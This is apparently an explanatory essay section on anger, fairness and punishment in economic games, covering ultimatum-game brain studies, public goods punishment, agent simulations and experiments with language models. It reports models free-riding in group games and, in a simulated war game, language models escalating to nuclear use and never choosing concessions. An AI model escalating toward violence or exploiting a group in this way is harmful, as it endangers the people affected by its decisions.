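A refusal is a costly conflict if both players would have preferred an even split to nothing. It can still be rational, since the responder may prefer going home with nothing to watching a stranger keep €9. The more useful question is whether people refuse because they are angry.

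In 2003 Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned responders' brains during the game. *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* describes this first imaging study, which found that unfair offers activated the anterior insula, a region researchers associate with emotion. In a later study, the same region responded when participants played on someone else's behalf and that person got the unfair offer.

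*Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* compares the ultimatum game with an "impunity game", in which a responder who refuses an offer loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. In both games, the insula was more active when people received and refused unfair offers, but people refused more often in the ultimatum game, where refusing also takes away the proposer's share. So at least part of the motive is to punish, and similar brain responses can accompany different behaviour.

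### Players with damaged brains

Brain scans show activity that accompanies a choice, but not whether that activity causes it. Patients with brain damage offer a better test. *Lesion evidence for a causal role of the insula* (Nitsch, Strenger and colleagues, 2021) compared 30 stroke patients with damage to the insula with 30 whose strokes had spared it. The groups had the same mix of men and women, an average age of about 72 and similar levels of disability. Each patient responded to 55 offers from a computer, each presented as coming from a different person.

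The table shows how often each group accepted. The proposer's average earnings are calculated from these rates. For example, a proposer who offers €3 keeps €7 if the responder accepts.

| Offer out of €10 | Accepted, insula spared | Proposer's average | Accepted, insula damaged | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 21% | €1.89 | 38% | €3.45 |
| €2 | 25% | €2.00 | 49% | €3.92 |
| €3 | 29% | €2.05 | 59% | €4.13 |
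| €4 | 48% | €2.88 | 67% | €4.02 |
| €5 | 87% | €4.35 | 82% | €4.12 |

Patients with insula damage accepted unequal offers far more often than the comparison group did, but the groups hardly differed on even splits. If the insula produces anger at unequal offers, then reduced anger made any given unequal offer less likely to be rejected.

The computer in this experiment made a fixed set of offers, whereas real proposers can adjust theirs to the responder. Facing the patients with an intact insula, a proposer who cared only about money would offer half, and 13 per cent of those offers would be rejected. Facing the other patients, the same proposer would earn as much by offering €3 as by offering €5, and 41 per cent of the €3 offers would be rejected. Calmer responders could therefore receive worse offers and reach fewer deals. According to the review of neuroeconomic games, when the same two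 people play repeatedly, the responder's record of acceptance typically influences what the proposer offers.

Nitsch and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to the choices, in which an offer is worth

own share − i × (other's share − own share),

where i measures how much the responder dislikes getting less than the other player. With i at 0.5, an offer of €2 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the responder refuses it, while €3 is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. The estimated i was lower in patients with insula damage, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. Their choices were no more erratic than the other group's.

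There are several reasons for caution. The insula patients had lost more than three times as much brain tissue on average, and patients with more damage of any kind accepted more offers. The statistical adjustment for this may have been imperfect. An earlier study with only seven insula patients found no difference in acceptance. The researchers did not ask patients how they felt, so the link to emotion is an inference. Other studies have found that insula damage makes people worse at adjusting their bets to the odds, so these patients may also be worse at calculating, not just less emotional.

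Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, has the opposite effect. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel tested patients with this damage. According to *The role of social cognition in decision making*, they refused unfair offers more often than the comparison groups did, although their reduced emotional responses might be expected to make them take the money. Yet in hypothetical moral dilemmas, patients with the same kind of damage were unusually willing to push a man in front of a trolley, which looks like cold calculation. The article concludes that a general loss of emotion cannot explain both results. It also points out that the game involved real money, while the dilemmas involved no actual decision.

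Self-control also seems to matter. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* reports that people who were better at holding back an automatic response accepted more unequal splits, and so earned more money. A person may feel as insulted as another responder and still take the €2. The evidence from people suggests that some emotional responses lead to refusals, but not that less emotional people always refuse less often.

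### Paying to punish free-riders

Anger costs players money in the ultimatum game, but it can protect a group's income in a public goods game. In the version described in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, four players each receive 20 units, which they can keep or put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. Each unit a player contributes returns only 0.4 to that player, so someone who cares only about money contributes nothing.

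If all four players contribute everything, each gets 32. If one player keeps their 20 units, that free-rider gets 44 and the others get 24 each. If nobody contributes, each gets 20. These are the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in 2002 that people contributed more when they could pay to punish each other. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free-riders. Suppose the three contributors each spend 2 units to take 6 units each from the free-rider. The free-rider ends up with 26, less than the 32 they would have had by contributing. But each punisher drops from 24 to 22, so a calculating player who will never meet the free-rider again would not punish.

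*Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators* notes that people punish even when they are anonymous and can gain neither money nor reputation. They may enjoy punishing. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* describes a brain-imaging study in which planning an effective punishment activated the striatum, an area that helps people learn which actions are rewarding. Players with a stronger response there were willing to pay more to punish.

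Even when punishment works, it lowers the group's income at first. In the example, the group's total income is 128 if everyone contributes and 116 with one free-rider, but only 92 once the others have punished him. The group recovers the 24 units lost to punishment in two rounds if he contributes from then on, but may never recover them if the punishment makes him want revenge.

Some players punish those who contribute the most, and Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014), in *Justine Effect*, studied groups of twelve to find out why. Players can also sustain contributions without anger. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could keep cooperation high over many rounds without punishment.

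Anger therefore works in this game roughly as it did for the vengeful farmer, whose temper kept thieves away. Less emotion would mean less punishment, but perhaps also less cooperation.

### Simulated players with preferences but no feelings

A simulation can test whether a behaviour still occurs without emotion. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, simulated the evolution of agents that maximise expected utility in public goods games. The agents all defected when selfish preferences prevailed and coordinated when other-regarding preferences did. Hetzer and Sornette conclude that people in the laboratory punish defectors because they dislike ending up with less than others.

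That dislike is a preference, like the i in the ultimatum game formula, so an agent could have it and punish calmly. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* uses a related simulation and treats the laboratory results as a snapshot of traits that developed over tens of thousands of years. The simulation is therefore of little use for studying how a player's mood changes during a game, which is where a model of anger or gratitude would differ most from a model of fixed preferences.

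In *Rationality in context*, Klein, Marx and Scheller (2020) simulated agents that made decisions in different ways. Those that maximised expected utility did worse than some that used cruder methods. Pairs of agents bargain over a surplus worth 4 per round, and each can demand 3 or 1. If both demand 3, they get nothing and try again in the next round. Once either demands 1, they keep the resulting division until the match ends. If both demand 1 at once, they get 2 each.

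Suppose a match lasts ten rounds, and A is prepared to hold out for three and B for five. After three wasted rounds, A backs down and collects 1 in each of the remaining seven rounds while B collects 3. A ends up with 7 and B with 21, so together they have lost 12 of a possible 40. B now knows exactly how long A held out, but A knows only that B would have held out for more than three rounds.

The main simulation had 100 agents, 20 of each of five types:

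| Type | How it decides when to back down |
|---|---|
| Maximiser | Picks the time with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about others |
| Experimenter | Does the same nine times out of ten, and otherwise never backs down |
| Maximax | Never backs down |
| Maximin | Backs down immediately |
| Increase-decrease | Holds out one round longer after winning and one round less after losing |

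Experimenters earned more than maximisers in every setting that Klein and colleagues tested. Agents that never backed down often did too, while those that backed down immediately usually earned the least. Maximisers did badly because they often gave in first. This meant they rarely learned how long tough opponents would last, so they came to underestimate the benefit of holding out.

To check this explanation, Klein and colleagues added agents that behaved like experimenters but ignored whatever they learned from never backing down. These agents earned less than the real experimenters, so the information itself was valuable.

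Klein and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is too narrow a standard of rationality. Their simulation shows that short-sighted calculation can be self-defeating, but it does not seem to show that rational agents do badly, because their maximisers considered only the payoff from the next match. An agent that wanted to maximise its lifetime wealth would also value what it could learn by holding out, and would sometimes experiment for that reason.

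In the simulation, two agents that always back down get 20 each from a ten-round match, while two that never back down get nothing. The stubborn strategy still often earned more on average, but only because other agents gave way. When Klein and colleagues added a moderate cost of living and removed agents that ran out of money, the agents that backed down immediately were the most likely to survive. They were poorer on average but never went long without income. The stubborn agents caused deadlocks without being proud or angry.

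### Language models that see emotional faces

Language models can also play these games and respond to a counterpart's apparent feelings. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted counterparts. Each player earned 5 points for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 7 points and the cooperator got 2.

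Before the game, the model was told that its counterpart had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. The counterpart then followed either a generous strategy, which always rewarded cooperation, or an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating. After each round, the model received a picture of a computer-generated face. A "cooperative" face showed joy after both players cooperated and regret after the counterpart exploited the model. A "competitive" face showed the reverse. Both showed anger when the model exploited the counterpart. A third kind of face was always neutral.

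The older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated 54.6 per cent of the time when their counterpart had a cooperative face and 43.6 per cent when it had a competitive one. These figures come from an analysis that also included data from an earlier experiment with people, so they may not describe the models alone. Gemini reacted to the faces much more strongly than the other two, whose reactions were closer in size to those of people.

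Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, showed no overall effect of the faces. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 relied mainly on what the counterpart did, cooperating 91.2 per cent of the time with generous counterparts and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. When de Melo and colleagues analysed each model separately, only Gemini 3 showed a significant effect of emotion. The faces still affected the models' expectations, and they affected decisions when other clues conflicted, for example when a counterpart with a bad reputation behaved generously.

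The experiment varied the emotion the counterpart displayed but did not make the model itself angry or calm. It therefore provides evidence on whether showing emotion can win cooperation, as a vengeful farmer's reputation might, but almost none on whether an agent with emotions fights more.

Even the comparison between older and newer models is uncertain. The two generations differ in their training as well as in whether they reason at length. The reasoning models played 10 games in each condition and the older ones 39, so a small effect would be harder to detect in the reasoning models. The reasoning models also had to explain every decision, which De Melo and colleagues had not required in the older models' main games because asking for explanations can change behaviour.

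The last round tested calculation more directly because nobody could punish a defection in it. Defecting against a generous counterpart would usually earn 7 points instead of 5. All three models understood the game, but they played this round differently. GPT-5.2 always defected, and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated with a counterpart that had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more when the counterpart's face was cooperative.

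In an earlier experiment, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then ran the strategies as computer programs for 1,000 rounds. With the simplest instructions, GPT-4o's aggressive programs outscored its cooperative ones, averaging 2.09 points a round against 1.55. But two cooperative programs playing each other averaged 3 points each, while two aggressive ones averaged only 1.81. However, an instruction to be aggressive is closer to a fixed preference than to temporary anger.

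### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

If emotion helps groups cooperate, language models that calculate more might cooperate less. There is some evidence of this in public goods games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which models tuned for reasoning contributed less than other models and left more of the cost to the rest of the group.

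This is what theory predicts for players who care only about their own points, and it leaves everyone worse off. But in de Melo and colleagues' two-player game, the reasoning models cooperated no less than the older models, in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds compared with 43 to 57 per cent. The structure of the two games may explain the difference. A player who defects against a single partner can expect that partner to respond, so cooperating can be in the player's own interest. In a group without punishment, players can respond to a free-rider only by withholding contributions from everybody.

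Teo's own experiments suggest that some models don't reason through the game. The experiments used Qwen 2.5, an older family of models whose weights anyone can download, at six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game. People in the same game start by contributing about half of their money, then gradually give less as others disappoint them. The models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size.

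The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as players who plan ahead might, but they did not defect in the final round even when the instructions identified it. Teo infers that they had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and were not working out the consequences round by round. Versions trained to follow instructions also contributed more at the start than versions without that training, so the models' apparent generosity may come partly from the way developers turn a language model into a helpful assistant.

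Not all models behave this way. Teo also describes Affonso's comparison of 25 models across 38 games, in which the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative one, and models did defect in the last round. A general claim that language models are cooperative, or that they are selfish, is unlikely to be true.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a war game in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

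No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender. Losing sides sometimes reduced the level of violence, and 45 times a model chose to return all its forces to where they had been before the crisis. Payne classes that option as the status quo, although many people would call it a withdrawal.

According to the paper, 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) involved nuclear use at the tactical level, meaning limited strikes on military targets, or higher. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Press accounts have confused this figure with the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats, which is also 95 per cent in the paper. In King's College London's release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the headline figure refers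 to threats, but a quotation from Payne further down uses it for tactical use.

The count of nuclear use includes every choice at or above the level of a limited strike, even though two of the higher options are threats to strike cities. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic strikes or higher | Full strategic war |
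|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose full strategic war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, which sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It was restrained in its four games without one and lost them all to the other models. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, and its typical peak of escalation rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. Panic isn't needed to explain this change, since a side that is about to lose everything on the final turn has little to lose by gambling.

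The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a model that made a concession while its rival attacked would lose ground. A large enough lead won the game. The players could make announcements but could not sign a binding agreement, so the game didn't test whether they would accept a fair settlement if someone could enforce it.

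The instructions pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another, whichever side struck first would probably survive. One leader was ambitious, dramatic and tolerant of risk, and had staked his reputation on challenging the existing order. The other worried about his image. Models playing these leaders were imitating people who cared a good deal about what Hobbes called glory.

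In reply to a version of this objection, Payne argues that the historical framing cannot have determined the outcome, because the three models behaved very differently with the same profiles and scenarios. That is a fair point, but the framing could still have made all three more aggressive.

Payne suggests that the models may have crossed the nuclear threshold so readily because they lack fear. Intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, whereas the models discussed nuclear strikes mostly as a means to an end. Payne adds in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that they showed little horror, even though the simulation had reminded them how devastating a nuclear war would be.

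But Payne also suggests that people may be less restrained than they seem. The world has had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and nobody knows how leaders would behave in a crisis worse than any so far. The models may also have learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. To tell these explanations apart, people would have to play the same game under the same rules. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, but their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

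### Language models as stand-ins for rational agents

Language models may not behave like the unemotional players that the theory needs. They learned to write from people who boasted, threatened and held grudges, and they can reproduce what an angry person would do whether or not they feel anything. Payne mentions early research suggesting that emotional biases may be embedded in language itself. A model that escalates over an insult may be following a pattern in human writing, in which case its behaviour is poor evidence of what agents without emotions would do.

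A model may also calculate badly. De Melo and colleagues had their models play a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more points whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o justified one defection as safer because both players had defected in the previous round, which makes no sense in that game. The reasoning models cooperated every time, so this weakness may be disappearing.

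A subtler problem is that nobody knows exactly which goals guide a model's choices. Claude 4.6 gave up 2 points by cooperating in the last round. It may have missed the opportunity to gain them, or it may have given fairness more weight, as many people do. Its explanations don't establish which is true, because a model's stated reasons may not match what produced its choice. Even telling a model to "maximise your points" doesn't guarantee that points are its goal.

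Groups can also have similar overall cooperation rates even when their members play differently. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in a prisoner's dilemma that hundreds of people had played with their neighbours in a network. They then studied the model whose overall results were closest to the human ones. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. But in one network, cooperation rates varied more than twice as much between individual people as between simulated agents, and the agents also responded differently to their neighbours' latest choices. When the researchers made some agents choose at random, parts of the pattern moved closer to the human data, but the difference in responses to neighbours remained.
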